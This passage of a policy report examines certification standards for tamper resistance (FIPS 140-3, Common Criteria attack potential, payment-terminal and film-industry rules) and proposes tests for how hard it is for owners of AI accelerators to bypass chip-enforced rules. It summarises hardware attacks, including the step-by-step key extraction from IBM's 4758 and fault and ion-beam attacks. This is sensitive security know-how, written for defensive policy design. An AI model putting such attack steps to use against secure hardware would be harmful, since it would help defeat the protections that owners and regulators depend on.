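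According to Bryankel, Caliptra's developers publish the test results and pay outside firms to formally verify parts of the design. Work on testing continues, with CHIPS Alliance members presenting improvements for version 2.2 in October 2026. Caliptra's threat model includes voltage attacks and power measurements but excludes attacks that open the chip's package.

Neither design yet provides device-level governance on an accelerator. Google and Microsoft have committed to putting Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server products. Nvidia helped write the specification, but it lists no commitment from Nvidia to use Caliptra. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists both Caliptra and OpenTitan among the open projects in its security hardware. Google said in March that it expected OpenTitan to reach its data centers later in 2026. OpenTitan's project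 timeline records that the chip company Rivos had sent a design called Darjeeling for manufacture by October 2025.

A regulator could therefore start from designs already in commercial use, as the FlexHEG proposals recommend. But it should not count Caliptra and OpenTitan as independent implementations, because a flaw in a component they share could break both. Caliptra already reuses some of OpenTitan's components, according to *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks* by lowRISC, the nonprofit that maintains OpenTitan.

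## What current tamper-resistance standards measure

A regulator that wanted assurance about an AI chip's defenses would probably ask for a certificate from an independent laboratory. Several certification schemes exist, most of them written for encryption devices, bank cards and payment terminals. The bank card scheme adds together the estimated difficulty of finding an attack and the estimated difficulty of repeating it. The payment terminal scheme also sets a separate minimum difficulty for repeating the attack.

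### FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that encrypt data and hold keys. The standard, published as NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), covers 11 areas, including physical security, firmware and self-tests. Its detailed requirements come from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, whose new edition came out in February 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025).

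Utimaco (2021), a maker of security modules, summarizes the physical requirements for the four levels, apparently using the wording of the previous edition. Level 1 requires production-grade parts, and Level 2 requires locks or tamper evidence. Level 3 requires the module to detect and respond to the opening of its covers and doors, and Level 4 requires the detection to surround the module completely.

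The current edition is stricter at its highest levels. AMD's *Physical Security* explains that a module's tamper response should immediately erase any unprotected secrets. At Level 3, the module must also either protect itself against abnormal voltages and temperatures or pass tests showing that they don't compromise it. At Level 4, it must have the built-in protection and also defend against deliberately induced faults, the kind of attack that defeated the RP2350.

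Under FIPS 140-3, the laboratory checks that the required features are present and work as described. It doesn't estimate how much time or money it would take to defeat them, so the standard measures neither the first-break cost nor the repeat cost. ISO/IEC (2020) relates the levels to the sensitivity of the data, from low-value administrative records to million-dollar transfers, and to the setting, from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location. It doesn't relate them to the number of identical modules in use, so a design could earn the same level whether a bank owned two of the modules or an AI company owned 100,000.

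Very few products have reached Level 4. The best known are IBM's cryptographic coprocessors, plug-in cards that banks use to protect keys and PINs. Most other hardware modules reach only Level 2 or 3.

A FIPS certificate applies to particular hardware and firmware versions. When a manufacturer fixes a flaw, the certificate doesn't cover the new firmware until NIST's validation program accepts the change, which may require more laboratory work. The payment card industry has a similar rule for the security modules that handle its keys. A module complies only while running approved firmware, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PTS HSM Technical FAQs* (2021).

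This rule stops manufacturers from certifying one product and shipping another. But it can force a customer to choose between certified firmware with a known flaw and uncertified firmware that fixes it. An owner who wanted to keep the flaw could cite the certificate as a reason not to update.

### The attack on IBM's 4758

In 1998 IBM's 4758 coprocessor became the first product to reach Level 4, under an earlier edition of the standard. Its enclosure would erase the keys inside if someone drilled into it. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, of the University of Cambridge, extracted keys from a 4758 without touching the enclosure. They attacked the Common Cryptographic Architecture, the IBM software through which banks used the card, by sending it valid commands in an order its designers had not anticipated:

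1. They used a command for assembling a key from several parts to create thousands of related keys inside the card, and had the card encrypt the same test value with each one.
2. They programmed a $995 circuit board to try every possible key until one reproduced any of the encrypted values. Finding one particular key would have taken the board decades, but finding any one of thousands took about two days.
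3. They now knew the value of a key that the card trusted, so they told the card to export its other keys encrypted with that one, and decrypted them.

The attack required about 20 minutes with the card and the authority of one bank employee who was allowed to combine key parts. IBM fixed the software in early 2002.

The certificate was accurate, because it covered only the hardware and the lowest layer of firmware, but the safety of the bank's keys also depended on the software above that layer. Anyone with the same access to another 4758 running the same software could repeat the attack with 20 minutes of work and two days of computing, and the card would show no damage. Bank employees don't usually have that access, but the owner of an accelerator can send it any command at any time.

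Petrie and Aarne's design goals for FlexHEG reflect this difference. They require security against non-invasive attacks, because these scale to many devices, but only "resistance" to invasive ones. The FIPS levels don't sort attacks this way. A manufacturer can move from Level 3 to Level 4 partly by improving the enclosure, which would do nothing to stop an attack like Bond and Clayton's.

### Common Criteria and attack potential

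Common Criteria is an international framework in which a laboratory tests a product against its maker's security claims. The laboratory looks for attacks and gives each a score for "attack potential," which reflects the effort and resources the attack requires. The attack with the lowest score determines the product's resistance.

According to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, the general method gives a single score for finding and using an attack. The smartcard industry scores the two separately. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains that users of the certificates need to know how much effort an attack takes "once a script is published on the Internet." The second and current version of these rules became applicable in December 2025, according to ENISA's *Application of Attack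 Potential to Smartcards* (2024).

The first score, for "identification," covers the work of developing the attack and demonstrating it once. The second, for "exploitation," covers the work of attacking another device of the same kind. For this second score, the laboratory assumes a different attacker follows the first attacker's written instructions. The two scores correspond closely to the first-break cost and the repeat cost. The table shows the points available for each factor.

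| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time, from under an hour to over a month | 0–5 | 0–8 |
| Expertise, from none to experts in several fields | 0–7 | 0–6 |
| Knowledge of the design, from public to closely guarded | 0–9 | 0–5 |
| Samples needed, from under 10 to over 100 | 0–3 | 0–6 |
| Equipment, from none to several kinds of rare or very expensive tools | 0–7 | 0–8 |
| Special test samples that make attacks easier | 0–9 | Not allowed |

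In exceptional cases the laboratory can give one or two extra points for an attack that would take more than four months. It can also give extra points if the chip's package is hard to remove. It then adds the two scores. A total of 0 to 15 earns no rating, 16 to 20 is Basic, 21 to 24 is Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 is Moderate, and 31 or more is High.

The scheme assigns more points for time and equipment in the exploitation phase than in the identification phase, so it gives some extra weight to attacks that stay difficult after they are identified. For example, work that takes more than an hour but less than a day scores one point in identification and three in exploitation.

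### How a class break can score High

Because the laboratory adds the scores for the first break and for repeating it, the total can be high even when the repeat is very easy. Suppose a state wants to break an accelerator's boot ROM. It steals design files that only a few people at the manufacturer can see, ruins 20 chips, and employs experts in reverse engineering and software attacks for several months. Using a high-end ion beam and emission microscope, they find a flaw that anyone with an ordinary computer can exploit in less than an hour.

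The table compares this attack with IOActive's ion beam attack on the RP2350, which took one to two weeks to develop and one to two days to repeat on each further chip. The scores are illustrative, since no laboratory has issued them.

| Factor | Boot ROM flaw: identification | Boot ROM flaw: exploitation | Ion beam: identification | Ion beam: exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
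| Expertise | 7 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Samples | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 7 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Subtotal | 29 | 2 | 13 | 14 |
| **Total** | **31 (High)** | | **27 (Moderate)** | |

If these were the easiest attacks on two different chips, the chip with the boot ROM flaw would get the better rating. Yet someone with 100,000 of those chips could unlock them all with a program, while unlocking the other kind would take a day or two at an ion beam for each chip. The second chip, though rated Moderate, is therefore much safer for a rule that covers a whole fleet.

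In terms of the earlier cost formula, adding the two scores is like calculating the cost of an attack that frees only one chip. That sum is useful if the attacker wants one person's bank card or one copy of a model's weights. It is much less useful for a rule that an owner has to break on thousands of chips.

The rules do account for shared secrets. If the first attacker extracts a master key that every device holds, the laboratory normally gives no points for exploitation, because the instructions can include the key. The rating can still be high. An attack that required more than a month, experts in several fields, the most closely guarded design information, more than 100 samples and several kinds of rare equipment would score 31 for identification alone.

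The scheme does catch class breaks that take few resources to find. Suppose an expert took more than a month to develop the attack on AMD's Milan processors, using public information, a few samples and an ordinary computer. Identification would score 11 points. If repeating the attack took less than an hour and no expertise, exploitation would add two, and the total of 13 would be too low for a rating.

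Laboratories have long had to add the two scores, and Common Criteria (2013) dates the explicit wording of this rule to December 2007. ENISA justifies the rule by saying that the two phases together make up the complete attack. A laboratory's confidential report contains the separate scores, so a regulator with access to it could look at exploitation alone. The public certificate gives only the level the product reached.

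### How laboratories arrive at the scores

ENISA notes that evaluators often estimate the exploitation score, which rates the difficulty of repeating an attack, instead of repeating the attack in full. This saves money, but even a scheme that scores repetition separately may then include no measurement of how long it would take to attack the tenth or thirtieth device.

Evaluators also have much less time than a determined owner. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new smartcard chip and says that an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product. Evaluators can extrapolate from solid measurements, such as how quickly a key leaks through a chip's power consumption, but not to a flaw that nobody has found. A laboratory may therefore miss a flaw that an owner would find in three years.

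Some of the detailed rules would suit accelerators well. One covers "sibling products," which share features with the certified device but have weaker protection. If an attacker could practice on a sibling that is easy to buy, the laboratory has to take that into account. This rule could matter for accelerators because Nvidia sells workstation and data center cards with the same processor design.

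Another rule accounts for attack techniques becoming routine. When an evaluator invents a new type of attack, the time spent developing it adds to the attack's score only until a date set by the certification authority. After that, the same attack scores lower on every product. A product rated High in 2026 might therefore not get the same rating in 2030, even if nobody had found a new flaw.

ENISA's guidance on attacks that are too slow to be useful comes closest to addressing class breaks. If each card has its own keys and the issuer deactivates them within days of a reported loss, an attack that takes a week is impractical. If all the cards share the same keys, an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. But an AI company would not report its own chips as stolen, so a regulator couldn't assume that a slow attack would come too late.

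The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021) extends the split scores beyond smartcards to software that logs people in to websites. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) sets out separate EU rules for equipment with a protective enclosure. These might be a better starting point for a sealed server than rules written for a bank card.

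### Payment terminals

A payment terminal resembles an accelerator more closely than a bank card does, because it spends years in a shop where dishonest staff may have plenty of time alone with it. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* (2022), which sets the payment industry's rules for terminals, states that "virtually any physical barrier can be defeated with sufficient time and effort," and so requires a minimum attack score instead of an unbreakable device.

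Unlike the smartcard rules, it also sets a minimum for exploitation alone. The table gives the main figures from version 6.1.

| Attack | Minimum total | Minimum for exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting the keys that protect PINs | 35 | 15 |
| Bugging the keypad to record PINs | 26 | 13 |
| Tampering with the chip card reader | 20 | 10 |
| Changing the prompts on the screen to trick customers | 18 | 9 |
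| Getting at card data as the terminal reads it | 16 | 8 |

Under these rules, an extremely difficult first break can't make up for an attack that is easy to repeat. The PCI council uses its own scoring tables, so its points aren't interchangeable with ENISA's. But an attack that anyone could repeat in under an hour with an ordinary computer would presumably fall far short of 13 points for exploitation.

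The council also requires manufacturers to put a unique, unpredictable secret in each terminal. Its firmware approvals expire after three years, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep their software up to date.

These rules still have gaps as a defense against class breaks. The minimum applies to "initial exploitation" of a device, so it doesn't show whether attacking the thousandth terminal would be cheaper than attacking the second. A criminal workshop that builds a jig to open terminals quickly could reduce the cost of each later attack without affecting the score. The minimums apply mostly to physical attacks. For most software requirements, such as correct handling of unexpected commands, the terminal simply passes or fails. A terminal with a flaw like the one in the 4758's software would pass if the laboratory missed the flaw.

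The council has since published version 7.0 of the rules, with 59 changed requirements (Malone, 2025, *Just Published*). One change allows some keys to survive tampering if an attacker would have to destroy the processor to extract them and the design has forward secrecy, meaning that a stolen key doesn't expose earlier messages. This is reasonable for a shop, where somebody would notice a dead terminal. It would be less reassuring for AI chips, because a company with spare accelerators could sacrifice one to extract its keys.

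### Film-industry rules

Hollywood studios have the most direct experience of class breaks. MovieLabs, their joint research company, describes the threat as "hack one, hack all" in its specification for protecting high-value video (MovieLabs 2018). Breaking the protection on one device often breaks it on a wide class of devices, and the same method often works on the next film.

The specification's answer is a section called "Hack One, Only Hack One." It has several requirements:

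- The system must encrypt each license so that only the device it was issued for can use it. Stealing the keys of some devices must not make it easier to work out the keys of others.
- Security software must vary between platforms and between versions, so that an attack on one is unlikely to work on another.
- Breaking one film must leave an attacker with more work to do on the next. Giving each film its own encryption key isn't enough to meet this requirement.

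Other sections, on recovery, require the operator to be able to revoke individual devices, whole classes of devices and old versions of the software. The operator must also watch for breaches, update its security software proactively, and have agreements in place for a rapid response. Another rule requires manufacturers to stop development code from running on devices sold to the public. Nvidia's mining limiter first failed because of such code, in the test driver that the company released by mistake.

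These rules are meant to limit the spread of a break, but they don't measure it. The specification gives no score or minimum cost for repeating an attack. Copyright and Technology's *MovieLabs Releases Best Practices for Video Content Protection* (2013) described the original version as a compendium of best practices, without nearly enough detail to build from. Each studio decides which parts to require. The specification calls for outside parties to help certify systems, but a certifier would have to decide how different two versions of the software needed to be.

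The unit of protection, the platform, is also too large for an AI fleet. The specification requires that a break on one platform stay on that platform and that software vary by platform and version. A data center with 100,000 identical accelerators running the same firmware would have only one platform and one version, so the diversity rule would not stop a firmware attack from working on every chip.

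One pirated copy of a film can supply everyone, so the specification also calls for hidden watermarks that help trace the leak. MovieLabs' *Distribution Technology* reports that partners have widely implemented the specification and that the latest version, from August 2024, adds practices for companies that run video services.

### Firmware recovery and code review

Two other programs deal with firmware, the part of a device where a class break is most likely to be easy to repeat. One is NIST SP 800-193, a set of guidelines on firmware resiliency published in 2018. The guidelines mainly address attacks that corrupt a computer's firmware and leave the machine unusable. Under them, a device should protect its firmware by accepting only authentic updates, detect unauthorized changes, and recover by restoring a good copy.

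The guidelines measure neither cost. They describe functions that a device should have, and a manufacturer can provide all of them without anyone estimating how hard they are to defeat. Like ordinary patching, the guidelines also assume that the owner cooperates. An owner who had changed the firmware to escape a rule would try to disable the recovery function. Restoring the authentic firmware also doesn't help if it contains the flaw, as it would in a typical class break.

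The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data center hardware designs, started a security review program called S.A.F.E. in 2023. Approved security companies examine the firmware of data center devices, including its source code, and publish a short report of their findings. The report includes the reviewed firmware's hash, which customers can compare with the hash in a device's attestation report to check that the device is running the reviewed code.

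A review of this kind can raise the first-break cost by removing flaws that an attacker would otherwise have found. It doesn't estimate that cost, or how easily an attacker could repeat an attack on a remaining flaw. Its main advantage over a FIPS certificate is that reviewers look for mistakes in the code itself, which is where the 4758's designers went wrong. But like any code review, it can miss flaws. The EDK II flaw survived for about 18 years in public code that auditors had examined.

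### Certificates for AI accelerators

No current data center accelerator appears to have a public certificate showing that the whole chip can resist tampering by its owner, probably because manufacturers pay for certificates that their customers want. For example, a laboratory that tested the H100 against its threat model for confidential computing would have no reason to try sophisticated physical attacks.

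Certificates for individual components are easier to obtain, but a regulator would have to read them carefully because each one covers only the parts inside a stated boundary. For an accelerator, that boundary could enclose an encryption circuit, a security processor on the chip, a separate security chip on the board, or an encryption library on the host computer. A FIPS certificate for the library would be good evidence that the encryption worked correctly, but it wouldn't show whether an owner could skip a license check in the firmware.

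Certifying a security processor would be more useful, but the certificate's value would still depend on how the rest of the accelerator used the processor. If the processor rejected an expired license but another controller could ignore that rejection, an attacker would target the other controller. The payment terminal rules address this problem by requiring the laboratory to check, when a manufacturer builds an approved component into a terminal, that the combination creates no new way to reach the PIN.

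Smartcard laboratories handle the problem with "composite" evaluations, in which they certify a chip first and then test the software that runs on it. ENISA puts the second stage at one to three person-months. An accelerator is far more complicated than a smartcard, with several controllers that each run their own firmware. A laboratory could probably evaluate a small root of trust in comparable time, but it would also have to establish that the rest of the accelerator can't compute unless the root of trust authorizes it.

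## What a standard for AI accelerators should require

No published standard appears to specify how hard it should be for the owner of an AI accelerator to bypass a rule that the chip enforces. Several proposals and drafts cover parts of the problem. Together with the attacks on existing devices, they suggest what such a standard could test.

### Proposals so far

O'Gara and colleagues propose routine audits against standards inspired by FIPS 140 but tailored to AI hardware. The standards would start from something like FIPS Levels 3 and 4 and add protection against side-channel attacks and requirements specific to high-performance chips. They note that much of the research on tamper protection concerns smartcards and microcontrollers, and that nobody has extensively tested such protection on chips that draw hundreds of watts. They call a device tamper-proof if tampering is beyond the capabilities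 and budget of "any relevant threat actor," so the label means little until someone specifies which actors count.

Ansari would set different standards for different attackers. Getting around a rule should cost companies and non-state groups more than complying with it. If a state attacks its own chips, the attack should leave evidence for inspectors, as in nuclear verification. For rules that restrict future use, Petrie and Aarne would also require chips to disable themselves when someone tampers with them.

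Two documents address state-level attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from an industry task force, assumes an adversary comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It requires tamper protection wherever an accelerator holds unencrypted data, but leaves the choice of mechanisms to each organization and doesn't specify how long those mechanisms must withstand attack. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that FIPS 140-3 was not designed explicitly with state attackers in mind, and calls for new specifications that go beyond it.

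Both documents are meant to protect an AI company's models from thieves, so they treat the chip's owner as the defender. Much of the engineering would also be useful for enforcing a rule on the owner. But an owner already has what a thief must work to get, including private access to the building, spare chips and years to experiment.

US government work is at an earlier stage. NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026), published in September, lists tiered levels of assurance and guidance for AI hardware among participants' priorities but sets no requirements. In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed a defense bill amendment that would have started an assessment of possible chip security mechanisms. The Commerce Department's November rule concerns who may buy chips. The rule restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries under arms embargoes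 and requires licenses for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

The committee text of the Chip Security Act, which Rehman quotes, requires "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable." A laboratory would have to decide what counts as reliable before it could test a chip against that wording.

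### Eight requirements

The table lists requirements that a laboratory or regulator could test. The last column gives the source of each requirement, or "inference" where it follows from the attacks and costs already described. The figures are illustrative.

| Requirement | Test | Pass condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated adversary and violation | Reviewers check that all the other tests assume the same attacker and violation | Figures for budget, staff, time and number of chips, and a statement of whether the attacker needs secrecy | Thiergart and colleagues for the adversary; inference for the violation |
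| Minimum repeat cost | One team breaks a chip, and another follows its instructions on more chips, recording the work on the second and tenth | Freeing enough chips for the violation would take more time or money than the attacker has | Inference |
| No secret that exposes other chips | Testers receive every secret from one chip and try to use it against another | They cannot sign for the second chip, unlock it or decrypt its data | Film-industry and payment terminal rules |
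| Maximum time to revoke and repair | The manufacturer and regulator hold a yearly drill with a mock flaw | Within 45 days, every chip has the repair or has stopped | Gekker and colleagues for deadlines; inference for the drill |
| Rollback protection | Testers try to load every older signed program, including diagnostic tools | None of them runs | Petrie and Aarne; inference for diagnostic tools |
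| Independent destructive testing | Outside laboratories take apart randomly chosen chips and trigger their defenses | The chips match the approved design and the defenses work | Aarne and Petrie |
| Repeated AI-assisted firmware review | Two teams search the code separately before production and every six months afterwards | No known exploitable flaw remains | NIST for AI-assisted analysis; inference for repetition |
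| Stated inspection rate, if the rule relies on evidence of tampering | Inspectors examine a mixture of tampered and untouched chips without knowing which is which | At the detection rate they achieve, the planned inspections have a 95% chance of catching the violation | Aarne and Petrie for random inspection; inference for the trial |

### Setting the minimum repeat cost

Stating an adversary costs almost nothing, but a manufacturer that chose its own would have a reason to choose a weak one. The regulator should therefore write this part. It should also state the violation, because the number of chips an attacker needs determines how much work each chip must require:

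minimum hours per chip = (number of technicians × hours each can work) / chips needed

Suppose the attacker has 100 technicians who can each work 2,000 hours before the regulator is able to respond. To prevent a violation that needs 20,000 chips, each chip must take at least 10 hours of work. If the violation needs only 2,000 chips, the minimum rises to 100 hours, so smaller violations are harder to prevent this way. For a company, the repeat cost should also exceed the benefit of freeing a chip. A state might pay more than a chip is worth, so time is usually the better measure.

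The tenth chip is a better guide than the second because technicians get faster with practice. In manufacturing, the time per unit often falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total output doubles. If the second chip takes 40 hours and the tenth takes 25, the time is falling by about 18% per doubling. The tenth chip's time is still above the 10-hour minimum, but if the trend continued, the time per chip would drop below 10 hours at around the 230th chip and average less than four hours over 20,000 chips. The 100 technicians would finish in under five months.

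A trend from ten chips is not a reliable guide to 20,000, because some steps will stop getting faster. The projection is still a good reason not to pass an accelerator on the tenth result alone. If the time per chip is still falling at that point, the laboratory should continue to 30 chips or more.

Ten accelerators would cost about $300,000, but finding the first attack could cost far more. Gekker and colleagues recommend giving the most advanced test teams insider credentials and full knowledge of the system. This would suit a test of the repeat cost, because the testers could spend less time on the first break. The manufacturer could also supply a few chips with a deliberate flaw, so that testers could measure how far a break spreads even if they found no flaw of their own. If they find nothing, the certificate should record how much effort they spent, such as "unbroken after two person-years",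 because a failed attempt doesn't prove that the chip is unbreakable.

The shortage of qualified testers may be a bigger obstacle than money. Gekker and colleagues say that no commercial service can fully simulate an attack by a well-resourced state, and suggest that governments test AI companies themselves, using their own intelligence about attackers. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. Their claim about the shortage is still credible, because it implies that Irregular can't fully provide the service either.

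### Secrets, repairs and old firmware

Testing for shared secrets is fairly cheap, because the manufacturer can hand over one chip's secrets and nobody has to extract them. It is harder to make sure that the manufacturer has handed over all of them, including keys that decrypt firmware, which manufacturers may regard as a way to protect trade secrets. Passing this test doesn't show that a chip's own secrets are hard to extract, as the attack on AMD's Milan processors demonstrated. The test of the repeat cost would reveal whether they are.

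Gekker and colleagues give example repair deadlines of two weeks for urgent flaws and four weeks for other serious ones, followed by retesting. If the repair takes two weeks and licenses last 30 days, an owner who refuses the new firmware could keep using the chips for up to 44 days after someone reports the flaw. The 45-day limit in the table is based on this total.

That is too slow for some violations. Based on Parshall's figures for training runs, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 15 days, so an owner would have barely enough time to finish three such runs before the deadline. Even with three-day licenses and a two-week repair, the owner would have 17 days, enough for one run. A regulator who wanted to stop a run of this size could not rely on repair alone. A run of 10^27 operations would take the same fleet about 146 days, which leaves plenty of time for a repair.

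Some flaws can't be repaired, so the standard should also require a written plan for a broken boot ROM. The plan might be to replace the chips, inspect their owners more often or stop accepting the chips' reports. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the Chip Security Act, as introduced, didn't specify how to verify a chip's location if someone had compromised its trusted execution environment, or what would happen to users who sent false signals.

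Certification must not delay a repair. If certifying a new firmware version takes months of laboratory tests, the regulator could provisionally approve it within days and finish the tests afterwards.

Rollback tests should cover everything the manufacturer has ever signed, including development tools like the driver that first bypassed Nvidia's mining limiter. Data center operators sometimes need to undo a faulty update, and for those cases the manufacturer can reissue the older code with its security flaws fixed and a new version number.

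### Laboratories, reviews and inspections

Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in every thousand. Laboratories would check that each device behaves as expected and can disable itself, then compare detailed images of the chip with the approved design. To save money, they could image only some of the sample. For a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, the sample would be 100 chips worth $3 million, or 0.1% of the fleet's value. The laboratory work would be an additional cost.

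The main purpose of such a large sample is to catch sabotage in the factory. If someone had altered 1,000 chips, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one, but if they had altered 100, the chance would be only about 10%. Design flaws are present in every chip, so testing more chips does little to reveal them. To find them, a laboratory should try many kinds of attack on a few chips.

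Aarne and Petrie want someone other than the manufacturer to run the tests, and would assign chips to laboratories at random. Gekker and colleagues recommend rotating auditors and keeping them separate from advisers. Buyers can do some simpler checks themselves. The draft from Thiergart and colleagues would have buyers test a sample before accepting delivery, to confirm that the accelerator rejects unsigned code and prevents the host computer from accessing its memory.

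Such testing is not yet routine. Ansari cites Brundage and colleagues, who judge that the highest level of AI auditing, which includes destroying hardware samples, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible." O'Gara and colleagues suggest that researchers without a manufacturer's help could start with reprogrammable chips called FPGAs, although the results might not apply to a finished accelerator.

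Firmware reviews need repeating because AI models keep getting better at finding flaws. Using two teams lets a regulator estimate how many flaws both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. If the searches were independent, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain. The real number is probably higher, because models trained on similar data tend to miss the same flaws. Gekker and colleagues raise this concern about using one AI agent to check another.

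Manufacturers may be reluctant to give outside teams their source code. The review before production matters most because it's the last chance to correct the boot ROM. If a later review finds a flaw there, the manufacturer can only carry out its plan for a broken boot ROM.

Inspectors also need to be tested in a blind trial. If they correctly identify all 30 tampered chips in the trial, their detection rate is probably at least 90%. At that rate, they would need to inspect about 165 randomly chosen chips to have a 95% chance of catching an owner who had tampered with 2,000 of 100,000 chips. The trial should also include untouched chips, because a false accusation could cause a diplomatic dispute.

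This requirement's main weakness is that the trial covers only the kinds of tampering its organizers thought of. Aarne and Petrie suggest having devices log when they are switched off, so that owners would have to explain the gaps. This could reveal some physical work that left no visible marks, if the owner couldn't alter the log.

### Testing a hypothetical accelerator

Suppose a manufacturer submits an accelerator that needs a new license every 30 days. Each chip generates its own device key, fuses record the oldest firmware it will accept, and a seal shows whether anyone has opened the package. The regulator's stated adversary is an owner of 100,000 of these chips who openly refuses to stop using them when the licenses expire. The owner has 100 technicians and needs 20,000 working chips within a year. The table shows invented but plausible results.

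| Requirement | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stated adversary and violation | The regulator has specified both | Pass |
| Minimum repeat cost | A voltage attack takes 40 hours on the second chip and 25 on the tenth, and is still getting faster | Fail |
| No secret that exposes other chips | All the chips share a key that decrypts firmware | Fail |
| Maximum time to revoke and repair | The drill takes 44 days, but there is no plan for a boot ROM flaw | Fail |
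| Rollback protection | The fuses block old firmware, but an old diagnostic program still runs and can skip the license check | Fail |
| Independent destructive testing | All 100 sampled chips match the design | Pass |
| Repeated AI-assisted firmware review | The manufacturer has fixed all 25 flaws that the teams found | Pass until the next review |
| Stated inspection rate | An open violator would not admit inspectors | Not applicable |

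The diagnostic program is the worst vulnerability because technicians could load it on every chip in minutes. It's also the easiest to fix, since the manufacturer can block the program before selling any chips. The manufacturer would probably have to change the circuitry to slow the voltage attack.

Once the manufacturer had blocked the program, the same accelerator might be good enough for a less demanding rule. Suppose the chips only report how much they compute, and a company wants to secretly falsify the reports of 2,000 chips. If it trusted only ten technicians to keep quiet, they would need about nine months to carry out the voltage attack. They would also have to break 2,000 seals, and about 165 inspections would probably expose the tampering. A boot ROM flaw could still defeat the rule without leaving a mark. A certificate should therefore name the rule and the adversary it covers,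 because a single security level would hide the difference between these two cases.

### Whether evidence of tampering is enough

Ansari's case for relying on evidence is partly practical, because seals and inspections exist now, whereas Ansari thinks hardware off-switches still need research and development. It is also political, because states already accept nuclear inspectors, who cannot shut down a reactor remotely.

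A chip that disables itself also creates problems for honest owners. Its sensors need power even during shipping, so O'Gara and colleagues discuss batteries and a continuous power supply. They also warn that false alarms could interfere with training. If 0.1% of a fleet of 100,000 chips gave a false alarm each year, there would be one about every four days. Large training runs, like Meta's for Llama 3, already cope with far more interruptions than that. An event such as an earthquake or a cooling failure would be much more damaging if it triggered thousands of sensors at once.

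Petrie and Aarne argue for self-disablement on the grounds that evidence of tampering can't stop an owner who no longer cares about being caught. By the time inspectors report broken seals or are turned away, the chips may already be running without restrictions.

The argument is convincing for licenses that must still bind a state after it abandons a treaty. Tamper evidence is a better choice for reporting rules, and for domestic rules where a court can order a data center to shut down.

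O'Gara and colleagues suggest a compromise between a broken seal and a destroyed chip, in which the chip could delete the key it needs to start up. The manufacturer could then inspect the chip and restore the key after a false alarm. An attacker might find a way to restore the key too, so a regulator would have to weigh that risk against the cost of destroying honest owners' chips.

### Whether to publish the design

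Makers of secure hardware often keep their defenses secret. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest FIPS 140 rating, made by IBM and Private Machines, and little public information about how any of them resists tampering. They think secrecy is common because attackers have a greater advantage in hardware than in cryptography. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four devices, although IBM's older 4758 has been publicly broken.

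Secrecy makes the first break more expensive, since an attacker has to work out the design before looking for weaknesses. But it does little to raise the cost of repeating the break on other chips. If secrecy added $20 million to the first break, an owner of 100,000 chips would pay an extra $200 per chip. A single leak of the design could remove that protection from every chip.

Aarne and Petrie point out that under a treaty, the most important attackers are the participating states, which would already know how the system worked. Secrecy would mostly keep out independent researchers who might find mistakes, and it would make the chips harder for rival states to trust. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They think backdoors would be harder to hide if designers from states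 that distrust each other had to justify every choice.

The case for secrecy is stronger when the attacker is a company that buys chips and has no access to the design files. It may also be reasonable to keep the exact positions of tamper sensors confidential, because attackers could use them to plan where to drill. O'Gara and colleagues suggest publishing how the governance mechanism works but withholding the rest of the chip's design to protect the manufacturer's trade secrets.

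Publishing the logic that checks licenses, signatures and firmware versions seems the better policy, especially for parts that nobody can update. The manufacturer should publish it before production, while any flaw that outsiders find is still cheap to fix. Testers should receive the entire design, including the confidential parts. Otherwise a chip could pass only because the testers lacked information that a state could steal.

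### Whether the mechanism could disable customers' chips

The previous requirements protect the regulator from the owner, but owners also need protection from the mechanism. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the agency claimed US experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. The agency gave little detail, so its accusation is weak evidence that the H20 had either function, but it does suggest that customers may distrust chips they suspect a foreign government can switch off.

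Nvidia opposes kill switches, and other critics object even to location tracking. *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, argues that mandatory location checks could make American chips less secure and endanger the systems that depend on them. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might take over enforcement mechanisms to disrupt lawful work. They compare hardware monitoring with the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which gave US agencies a way to listen to encrypted calls. Concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from being widely adopted.

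Sabotage could also be a class break. A thief who stole the key for a remote shutdown command could use it on every chip that accepted the command, and a rival state might do the same in a crisis. Aarne and Petrie consider having two blocs of countries design security hardware for each other's chips. They reject this for the processor that enforces the rules, because one bloc could hide a flaw in the license check and use it to restrict the other's chips.

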